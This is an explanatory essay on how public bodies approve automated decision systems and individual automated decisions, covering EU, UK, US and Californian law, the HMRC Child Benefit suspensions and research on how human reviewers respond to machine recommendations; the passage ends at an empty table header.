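# Approving Automated Systems versus Approving Individual Automated Decisions

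## What is approved, by whom and when

Public bodies have used computers in decisions about people since at least the 1960s. These decisions concern benefits, student grants, taxes, fines, permits and visas. The software may follow written rules or patterns learned from past cases. An automated decision system is any such technology that assists or replaces human judgment in a decision about a person. A public body can include human approval at two points. Under decision-level approval, a named human accepts, changes or rejects each automated output before it takes effect. Under system-level approval, a named person or body authorises a system for a class of decisions before the system makes any of them. Many public bodies use both.

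*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Informatiseringsbank, the agency that ran Dutch student finance, handled grant applications in the late 1980s. A clerk typed the student's form into a computer, which decided the application without any input from an official and printed the result for the agency to post. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Several people therefore contributed to a refusal without any of them having looked at that application and decided to refuse it. Parliament had passed the Student Finance Act of 1986, programmers had turned it into software, somebody in authority had put the software into service, and the clerk had entered the data.

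A generation earlier the question had an easy answer, because a student who was refused a grant could find the person who had refused it. Grant officers knew most of their students, phoned them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. Their reasons could be bad. Officers gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

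### Helping, signing and deciding

Decisions at the Dutch agency passed from officers to software in stages. In the 1960s officers made the decisions, and computers stored information and printed the results. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision that the officer could accept or reject, though Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice officers merely pressed a button to accept. From 1986 the computer decided alone. In the first arrangement a human decides with software's help, in the second a human signs the software's output, and in the third the software decides under an approved arrangement.

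People often confuse officials who decide with a machine's help with officials who only sign its decisions, because their role is the same on paper. The officers of the 1960s and the early 1980s, for example, were both formally responsible for assessing applications. The difference is whether the official can reach a different result from the machine. Meaningful review requires the time, information, competence and authority to do that. An official who lacks any of these is only signing a decision that the software has in effect already made.

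European data protection law has to draw this line because the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, explains that under the official guidelines "solely" means "without meaningful human intervention". The rule therefore still applies when a human accepts the output as a token gesture. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, a bank had refused credit based on a SCHUFA score. Although the bank formally made the decision, the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision because it played a determining role in the refusal. Palmiotto considers the case clear-cut because the evidence showed that the bank exercised no discretion. Courts will find the test harder to apply where officials do exercise some.

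Public bodies have a reason to describe their tools as only assisting officials. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and the level determined how closely officers examined an application. When a migrants' rights organisation and a law firm challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". An officer did make each final decision, but applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused. An officer reviewing a single application could not have seen this pattern. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court heard the case.

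The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any system that contributes to an administrative decision, even if the system only gives an officer a score or summary and the officer makes the final decision. The main exception is software that applies a clear legal criterion without judgment, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive's requirements depend on which of four impact levels applies.

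Software that decides alone often handles a very large number of cases. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that the computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that arrived each year. Civil servants handled the remaining child benefit claims, which carried a fraud flag or had international aspects that the database did not cover, so one agency can use different arrangements at the same time. Norway's immigration directorate divides the work by outcome. Software alone can grant certain residence and citizenship applications, as Palmiotto notes, and a caseworker assesses any it does not grant. A caseworker there therefore still handles adverse decisions, meaning those that refuse, withdraw or reduce something or impose a debt or penalty.

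### What the approver sees and can change

Four features separate the two forms of approval.

| Feature | Decision-level approval | System-level approval |
|---|---|---|
| Object approved | One output about one person | A system, together with the class of decisions it will make |
| Timing | After the software has run on the case, before the result takes effect | Before the system makes any decision in the class |
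| What the approver sees | One person's file and the output for it | Rules, data sources, test results and expected numbers of errors |
| What the approver can change | The outcome for that person | The rules, the data, the range of cases, or whether to use the system at all |

These features determine which mistakes an approver can catch. The head of department who refused a student over a car made a mistake about one person. A superior with the file could have reversed it, but that would have helped only that student. The designers of the Dutch student finance system wrote into the algorithm an interpretation of the travel expenses scheme that the administrative court later rejected. This was a systematic error, meaning one fault in a rule, model or data source that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. An official who checked a single grant against the agency's own software would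 have found nothing odd, but a lawyer who read the rule before the system went live could have caught the fault for every student.

System-level approval has its own weakness because it overlooks the individual person. Zouridis and colleagues argue that in large automated agencies, the people who build and refine the systems have taken over the role of the old front-line officials, although they "never see an individual case". Whoever authorises their work is usually even further removed from individual cases. The approver also decides in advance which facts can count. Under the old Dutch procedure for traffic offences, a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might persuade the public prosecutor to reduce the fine. After 1990, when cameras and a central computer took over, a given speed carried a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, and neither the law nor the collection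 agency made allowance for a missing sign.

An agency makes system-level choices even when nobody formally approves them. If it asks officials to sign every output, it has still chosen the rule that produces the outputs, and its designers have still decided what the vague words in the statute mean. Bovens and Zouridis asked in 2002 who checks these designers and to whom they are accountable. Having an official sign off on the system is one possible answer, because it records a named person as approving choices that would otherwise be attributed to a project team.

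### Answerability and liability

A signature identifies a person, but whether that person ever has to explain anything depends on the arrangements around the signature. The standard account of accountability, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, who may be an official or a whole organisation, is obliged to explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

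Answerability here means the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Some scholars use the word more narrowly. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses it only for the actor's opening explanation and treats questioning and consequences as later steps. The wider sense is more useful for judging approvals, because an official who explains a decision to nobody and risks nothing by it has hardly answered for it. For the same reason, Bovens says that transparency does not amount to accountability. An agency can publish every rule in its software without anyone having to defend those rules before a forum.

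Bovens also holds that accountability concerns what actors have already done. Approval comes beforehand and is a form of control. It supports later accountability by creating a record of who accepted what, and on what information, which a forum can use.

A recent British case shows how a lack of careful approval at the level of the system can affect individual decisions. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a large-scale comparison of its Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the country. It dropped an early check of payroll tax records that it had used in the pilot. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, and by April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them were eligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* (2026) found that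 governance was insufficient, that officials had taken key decisions without sufficient scrutiny, and that nobody had considered the effect on claimants or formally assessed the risks.

Several bodies questioned HMRC's approach afterwards. The House of Commons Treasury Committee called it cavalier in November 2025, and the auditors reported in June 2026. In September HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that he recognised the importance of their findings. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, also planned to hear witnesses. HMRC apologised to claimants and redesigned the process, so that people now have a month to prove their eligibility before payments stop. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

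Very little of this was legal liability, meaning a remedy or penalty that the law imposes for a wrong. Bovens counts liability as one of many consequences an actor may face, along with others such as bad publicity or a call for a minister's resignation. The forum need not impose these consequences itself. Auditors and ombudsmen, for example, usually cannot enforce their recommendations and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. A public body can also be liable when none of the people in it are. An agency may pay damages out of public funds while the official who approved the faulty rule does not have to explain that decision to anyone.

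The remaining problem is finding the right actor, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many officials handle a policy that outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a single body, or it can call the person at the top to answer for everyone, as the Treasury Committee's correspondence with HMRC's chief executive illustrates. In theory it can also pick any member to answer for the whole, though Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of blame. Finally, it can judge each official on their own contribution, which Bovens considers morally the most adequate approach, but this is also the most demanding because the forum has to know what each person did. Approval records matter most for this last approach, and they help only if the signatory had a real choice.

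### An invented agency

A hypothetical agency illustrates the difference between the two approvals. It handles 1,000,000 benefit claims a year, of which 10,000 come from people who are not eligible. Its automated system pays some claims and stops payment on others.

| | System pays | System stops payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible claims | 971,000 | 19,000 | 990,000 |
| Ineligible claims | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
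| Total | 972,000 | 28,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system stops 9,000 payments rightly and 19,000 wrongly, and it misses 1,000 ineligible claims. Its 20,000 wrong decisions are 2% of the total. A senior official who approves the system can truthfully say that it gets 98% of claims right and catches nine in ten of the ineligible ones. An official who has to approve each stopped payment reviews 28,000 files, and the system was wrong in 68% of them. Ineligible claims are rare, so even a small error rate among the eligible majority produces more wrong stops than right ones.

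The proportions are plausible. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the first rollout of its exercise concerned ineligible claimants, compared with 54% in the pilot. The equivalent figure for the invented agency is 32%.

Suppose officials at the invented agency must approve every stopped payment. They cannot correct the 1,000 ineligible claims that the system pays, because they never see them. They do see the 19,000 wrongful stops, but the file may not show what is wrong. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (2025) mentions reports that the travel data had missed Northern Ireland residents who flew out of Belfast and came home through the Republic of Ireland. An official with such a file sees a departure and no return. If the official lets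 the stop stand, it is unclear whether the official is answerable for the mistake or whoever accepted the travel data as evidence. If a senior person had knowingly accepted a 2% error rate, it is also unclear whether that person is answerable for each family whose money was wrongly stopped, or only for the total.

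## How approval of each decision works

Suppose the invented agency's software proposes to stop a woman's benefit because travel records show her leaving the country in March but have no record of her return. In fact, she flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin. An official must approve the stop before it takes effect. The value of that approval depends on what the official sees, what they can do about it, and what the agency keeps on record.

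Data protection authorities have described these conditions in the most detail. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, examined how human review fails. It added a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. Spain's authority, the AEPD, sets out criteria in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, and the Dutch authority, the AP, issued a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). These documents are guidance, and the EDPS warns that its checklist is not a compliance test.

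### What reaches the reviewer

The system's output has to be a proposal that takes effect only after an official approves it. If a payment has already stopped, the official is handling a complaint, and the recipient goes without money in the meantime. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, asks whether the procedure allows someone to intervene before the decision affects the person. An automated decision made just before boarding, for example, may cause a passenger to miss a flight before anyone with authority has looked at the case.

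The output also needs to include reasons. An official who sees only "stop payment" has nothing to check, but one who also sees "departure in March, no return recorded" can tell where the error might be. The EDPS checklist includes plain-language reasons and a confidence score, which is a statistical measure of how certain the system is. A score would not help the woman from Belfast, because software can assign high confidence to a conclusion drawn from an incomplete record. The EDPS paper also cautions that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions and may not show a model's limits in unusual cases, where a reviewer is most needed.

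The official then reviews the file. Under official EU guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, which the AP takes to include facts that the algorithm did not process. The AP warns that if reviewers cannot judge whether such facts matter, the decision may still legally count as fully automated. It gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look like a sign of fraud and an address field left blank because the person lives at a protected address. A human reviewer who knows how such things happen can catch the mistake, but only if the procedure lets them act on that knowledge.

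In the Belfast case, a phone call or a letter from a child's school might settle the matter, but the official would need permission to look for that evidence and time to wait for it. The AP notes that a request for more information can itself burden the person and that data protection law restricts the collection of unnecessary data, so the official should limit the search. The AEPD also wants reviewers to know how the agency collected its input data and what the system cannot do. The person who approved the travel data is more likely than the reviewer to know that it misses journeys through Dublin, and the reviewer may never think to ask about them unless that person passes the warning on.

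### The power to reach a different result

A reviewer needs authority to change the outcome. In an example from the AEPD, a prisoner applies for parole, and a judge receives a report containing an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. A prison officer who handles the paperwork can't change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement adds no review. The reviewer also needs enough expertise to dispute the output. For an automated diagnosis, the AEPD expects the reviewer to be a health professional in the relevant specialty.

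Reviewers may have formal authority to override an automated decision but be unable to use it in practice, and an auditor who reads only the rules would miss this. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS paper reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

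Reviewers can also face subtler pressure. The AEPD mentions limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, and harm to those who dispute them. The AP describes an insurance intermediary that tells its assessors not to find for the policyholder too often. For this reason, the EDPS checklist calls for the reviewer's job description to state the power to override explicitly, and for a formal mechanism that lets reviewers halt the entire system, without reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. The power to halt the system matters in the Belfast case because an official who sees three such files in a week can correct only those three payments, while the same fault is probably stopping payments in other officials' files.

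Whether reviewers have enough time is the easiest condition to test. The AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, or 21 pages a minute. Nobody can read that fast, so the reviewer can only sign the decisions without reading the reports in full. The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review.

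### Reasons, signature and record

After reaching a view, the official should write down the reasons for it, whether or not they agree with the system's output. Many agencies would be inclined to require reasons only for disagreement, but this makes agreeing quicker and means that only disagreement has to be defended. A note such as "No return recorded" only repeats the output, whereas "The claimant did not answer our letter, and the school has no record of the child since March" shows that the official looked for other evidence and gives the claimant something to contest.

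An official who signs a decision adopts both the result and the reasons as their own. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to review the case independently, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements. The EU AI Act has a similar two-person rule for certain biometric matches. The reviews need to be independent because a second signature adds little if the second reviewer relies on the first.

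Finally, the agency needs records that let someone else check the reviewers' work. The checklist suggests logging every override and auditing a defined share of all decisions, such as 10%, both favourable and unfavourable. The override rate alone is hard to interpret. In the invented agency, the software was wrong in 19,000 of the 28,000 stops it proposed. If officials overturned 5% of all proposed stops, or 1,400, at least 17,600 wrongful stops would remain. A manager who did not know the true error rate might take the 5% override rate as proof that the software was nearly always right.

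The agency needs cases where it independently knows the right answer to tell whether reviewers agree with the system because it is accurate or because they are not paying attention. The EDPS checklist suggests planting simulated errors and periodically having officials decide without the software's help. Experiments on how reviewers respond to wrong recommendations help indicate how far even a well-designed procedure can succeed.

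The EDPS would also object to the invented agency's system before any official signed anything. Under its checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its operator has fixed the problem. The agency's system fits that description because it is wrong in 68% of the stops it proposes, so having good reviewers would not excuse the person who approved it.

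### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Whether a decision is lawful can also depend on whether a human was genuinely involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts "solely" automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

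For a public body, the most important exception to Article 22 is usually the one for decisions authorised by law. The body can have officials genuinely review each decision, so that Article 22 does not apply, or it can rely on legislation that allows the system to decide alone. A token signature does not count as genuine review, and it does not replace the legislation. In an example from the EU guidelines, which the AEPD quotes, a system makes a recommendation and a person takes other factors into account before making the final decision, so Article 22 does not apply.

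Under the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case began when an applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

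The EU Court of Justice reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not have obtained the relevant information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision, or from the bank, because the bank generally would not have had it.

The ruling matters to public bodies that share data. Suppose a separate agency calculates the probability that a claimant has emigrated, and the benefits agency stops payment almost every time that probability is high. Under the Court's reasoning, the calculation itself could count as the decision, even if an official at the benefits agency later signs off on stopping the payment. The calculation would be harder to classify if the benefits agency departed from it in a third of cases.

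The EU had not amended Article 22 of the GDPR by 21 October 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article as a list of circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. Its proposal would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) argued that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. By March 2026 the member states' governments were discussing a compromise text which, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

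The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start only once Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Another part of the legislative package, on AI rules, was adopted on 29 June 2026 and is already law (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

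### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful". A minister can make regulations specifying when human involvement is or is not meaningful.

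Parliament thus moved the idea of meaningful involvement from guidance into statute, but it also made the consequences of lacking it less restrictive. Under the EU rule, an organisation with only token human review needs one of the three exceptions to make the decision. Under the British rule, it can generally make the decision without one if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data, so a decision about a disability benefit is likely to face a stricter rule than one about a parking permit.

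Under British law, then, a human can review most decisions after the software has made them, if the person affected asks. This is weaker than approval of each decision, because the woman from Belfast could have the decision reversed only after she had discovered it, understood it and objected, and her payments might already have stopped.

### A supervisor's signature in US tax law

American tax law treats automation in almost the opposite way to Article 22, whose protection applies when no human is involved in a decision. Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, which Congress enacted in 1998, bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who first determined it, or a higher official designated by the Treasury, has personally approved it in writing. The section exempts certain routine penalties, including those for filing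 or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

Section 6751(b) requires individual approval of some penalties but accepts those calculated by software as a class, and its history explains the difference. A Senate committee wanted penalties imposed where appropriate and not used as a bargaining chip. A supervisor could stop an employee from threatening a penalty to make a taxpayer settle. Software that applies the same formula to every return cannot be used to bargain this way, so the exemption fits the problem Congress had in mind. However, the exemption does not address faulty formulas, and the section does not require any named person to approve the program that calculates the penalties.

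In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court held that a penalty for a substantial understatement of tax was automatically calculated and needed no supervisor's approval. An IRS computer program had determined the penalty without a human examiner's involvement. If an employee had proposed the same type of penalty after examining a return, it would have needed approval. The exemption therefore depends on how the IRS determines a penalty, not on the type of penalty.

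Under Treasury regulations of December 2024, a penalty counts as automatic, and is exempt from supervisor approval, if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. If the taxpayer then challenges the penalty or the underlying tax, and an employee considers the response before the IRS takes the next formal step, a supervisor must approve the penalty. This directs human attention to disputed cases, which is sensible if taxpayers with good objections reply. But a taxpayer who never opens the letter, or does not understand it, gets no human review at this stage.

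Courts have argued more about when the supervisor must sign. In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), a federal appeals court in New York reasoned that approval makes sense only while the supervisor can still withhold it. The court required approval by the time the IRS either asserts the penalty in court or issues a notice of deficiency, the formal letter that allows a taxpayer to go to the Tax Court. The Tax Court later moved the deadline up to the first formal communication of the penalty to the taxpayer, because the IRS can use the threat of a penalty as leverage from then on. Two other appeals courts rejected that earlier deadline in 2022. The Eleventh Circuit allowed approval at any time before assessment, when the IRS formally records the penalty as owed, in *Kroner v. Commissioner*. The Ninth Circuit added in *Laidlaw's Harley Davidson Sales v. Commissioner* that the supervisor must still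 have discretion to refuse. The 2024 regulations generally require approval before the notice of deficiency for penalties that a taxpayer can dispute in the Tax Court before assessment.

The courts have been less demanding about the quality of the review. In *Belair Woods v. Commissioner* (2020), the Tax Court rejected the idea that an approval form must show how thoroughly the supervisor considered the penalty. A supervisor can therefore satisfy the section by signing the right form in time, even if the record shows little thought. The rule is easy to enforce because a judge can check a name and a date, but the European authorities would consider such a record weak evidence of meaningful review.

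### California's law on dismissals

California has tried to specify what the human must do when employers use automated systems in decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. The governor signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers include state and local government, so the law covers such decisions about public bodies' own staff, but not public bodies' decisions about benefits or permits.

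An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for such a decision. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files, examples of the employee's work or witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. It must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and give a human contact. The "primarily" threshold is useful because it stops an employer from avoiding every duty by adding a nominal reviewer, but the law does not define the term.

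The corroboration rule also has a gap, because it lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output instead of other evidence. In the AP's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. A reviewer who only rechecks the time records will confirm that the worker was late but miss the dentist's appointment that explains it. Rechecking the same data can expose a calculation error, but it may not reveal that the record is misleading.

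The law is narrower than a bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, as the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. The legislature also weakened the 2026 bill by removing workers' right to sue for damages, which appeared in earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The final text leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

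The rule on proof may matter more than the size of the penalty. In a case about sole reliance or missing corroboration, someone must first show that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. An employer whose only record is a manager's signature may struggle to prove either.

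## What reviewers do with a machine's recommendation

An official with enough time, full authority and a complete file may still approve a wrong recommendation. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting errors in a machine's output and counting how many reviewers catch.

Reviewers tend to catch few of a machine's errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They were no better at spotting false statements than at noticing omissions.

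Experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos did somewhat better in *EduPanel* (2026). They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught large errors more often, noticing 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. But noticing an error rarely changed the result. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A benefits official would be doing the same thing if they doubted a decision to stop a payment but signed it anyway.

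*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from law students reviewing debt cases. When a person sued for a debt does not respond, a US court can give the creditor a default judgment, but staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The researchers randomly divided 66 students into two groups and gave each student 12 real cases from Los Angeles. One group worked alone, while the other saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with links to the supporting passages in the case file.

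Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but sometimes accepted ones that unaided students avoided. The links probably helped, because a reviewer can check a quoted date much faster than find it in 55 pages of documents. Of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, students with the AI caught 17 and unaided students caught 11.

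The court itself had done much worse, granting all 92 requests in a random sample even though the researchers found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas court staff had no standard checklist and averaged about four minutes. The experiment therefore shows what review can achieve in better conditions than the court's.

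### When the recommendation discriminates

Unlike a missing document, which is a fault in one case, a biased model tilts many decisions in the same direction. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether reviewers correct such a model. The experiment, run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in summer 2023, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

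The researchers had 528 members of the public each add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained models to predict how well each would do. The professionals were shown 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to from each pair. Their pay depended on how a person they chose had performed. One group chose without AI. A second got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its model could lead them to discriminate.

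The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those working without AI tended to favour women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model reversed it, leading professionals to discriminate against women. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

The professionals often rejected the model's advice. Even when it rated one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. A manager who saw staff reject advice this often would probably conclude that they were reviewing it vigorously. Yet the discrimination got through because the professionals did not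 target the discriminatory advice when they disagreed. Someone who prefers one man to one woman may have a good reason, and the bias appears only across many choices.

A biased system also swayed American participants. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the system's racial bias, even when it was moderate. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that even participants who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions where the bias was severe.

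Reviewers may also follow advice selectively, when it fits a stereotype they already hold. In earlier experiments on public-sector decisions, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the European professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. The advice did not appear to amplify personal prejudice, but the professionals did not filter out the model's bias either.

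### Automation bias and its limits

Lawmakers were relying on human reviewers well before most of these experiments. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green argued that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't. If he is right, requiring a reviewer can make a faulty system look safe without making it safer.

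Much of that evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Later work suggests that the bias depends heavily on the reviewers' expertise and how familiar they are with the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work close to their own jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing familiar work.

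In a 2023 experiment described by the EDPS, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, both experienced and inexperienced radiologists were significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether reviewers have to account for their decisions. Green's general warning still holds, but the Los Angeles experiment shows that a well-designed tool and a good checklist can make review worthwhile.

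### The Allegheny call workers

Officials handling real cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often resisted a faulty system. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

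Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The county later disclosed this fault, which made it possible for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) to compare the scores that workers saw with the ones the model should have produced. The data covered 11,802 calls in which workers had a real choice.

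Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low and about 30% of the others. These choices appear to have been right, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

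Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The difference shows that they could recognise some false alarms, but they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. A wrongful stop at the invented agency resembles a score that is too high, because in both cases the system calls for action against someone when it should not. Workers' success with understated risks is therefore a weaker guide to how officials would handle wrongful stops.

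The comparison is also limited because the researchers studied past decisions and could not vary the working conditions to see which ones mattered. Their benchmark, the score the model should have shown, was only a prediction. Some families flagged by mistake may still have needed an investigation because of what the caller said. But the workers were trained and were making serious decisions about real children, conditions that no laboratory experiment can reproduce.

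### Why some reviewers succeed

The clearest difference between Allegheny and the European experiment is that Allegheny's reviewers had more information. Call workers heard the caller's account and could open the county's own records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. The hiring and lending professionals in the European experiment saw only the characteristics that the generic model used, because the researchers chose to give both the same information. A reviewer with no additional evidence has little basis for knowing when to disagree with a model.

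The Allegheny workers' experience may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, since they might never learn to interpret the records without a score. An agency could train new staff on cases without the system's output, but it would have to keep doing so even after the software had taken over most of the work.

Reviewers also need time to use the evidence they have. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier research linking time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on a machine. The Los Angeles tool was most useful where students had to search many pages for a fact, because it reduced the work of checking. It cut errors by 62% on the question of whether the file supported the amount of the debt. Errors fell by only 5% on the question of whether the creditor had asked for more than it originally claimed, which students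 could check in a few known places.

The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after their experiment complained that they seldom learned whether decisions made with AI had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. At the invented agency, an official who approves a wrongful stop would learn of the mistake only if the claimant complained and someone told the official the result.

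Disagreeing can also be riskier for reviewers than agreeing. The EDPS points out that they may hesitate to override a system in case it later proves right. An official who wrongly follows the system can point to its recommendation, but one who wrongly overrides it can be blamed personally. Allegheny's workers still closed about a third of the flagged cases, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval. Requiring approval need not deter reviewers from disagreeing if supervisors are willing to give it.

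### Why rare errors get through

Even an attentive reviewer struggles when nearly every recommendation is right. Suppose the invented agency's officials are as good as the experts who checked the teaching videos, and object to 44% of wrongful stops and 10% of justified ones. The table shows what happens across 28,000 proposed stops if the software improves and the officials stay equally alert.

| Proposed stops that are wrong | Wrongful stops caught | Wrongful stops missed | Mistaken objections | Share of objections that are right |
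|---|---|---|---|---|
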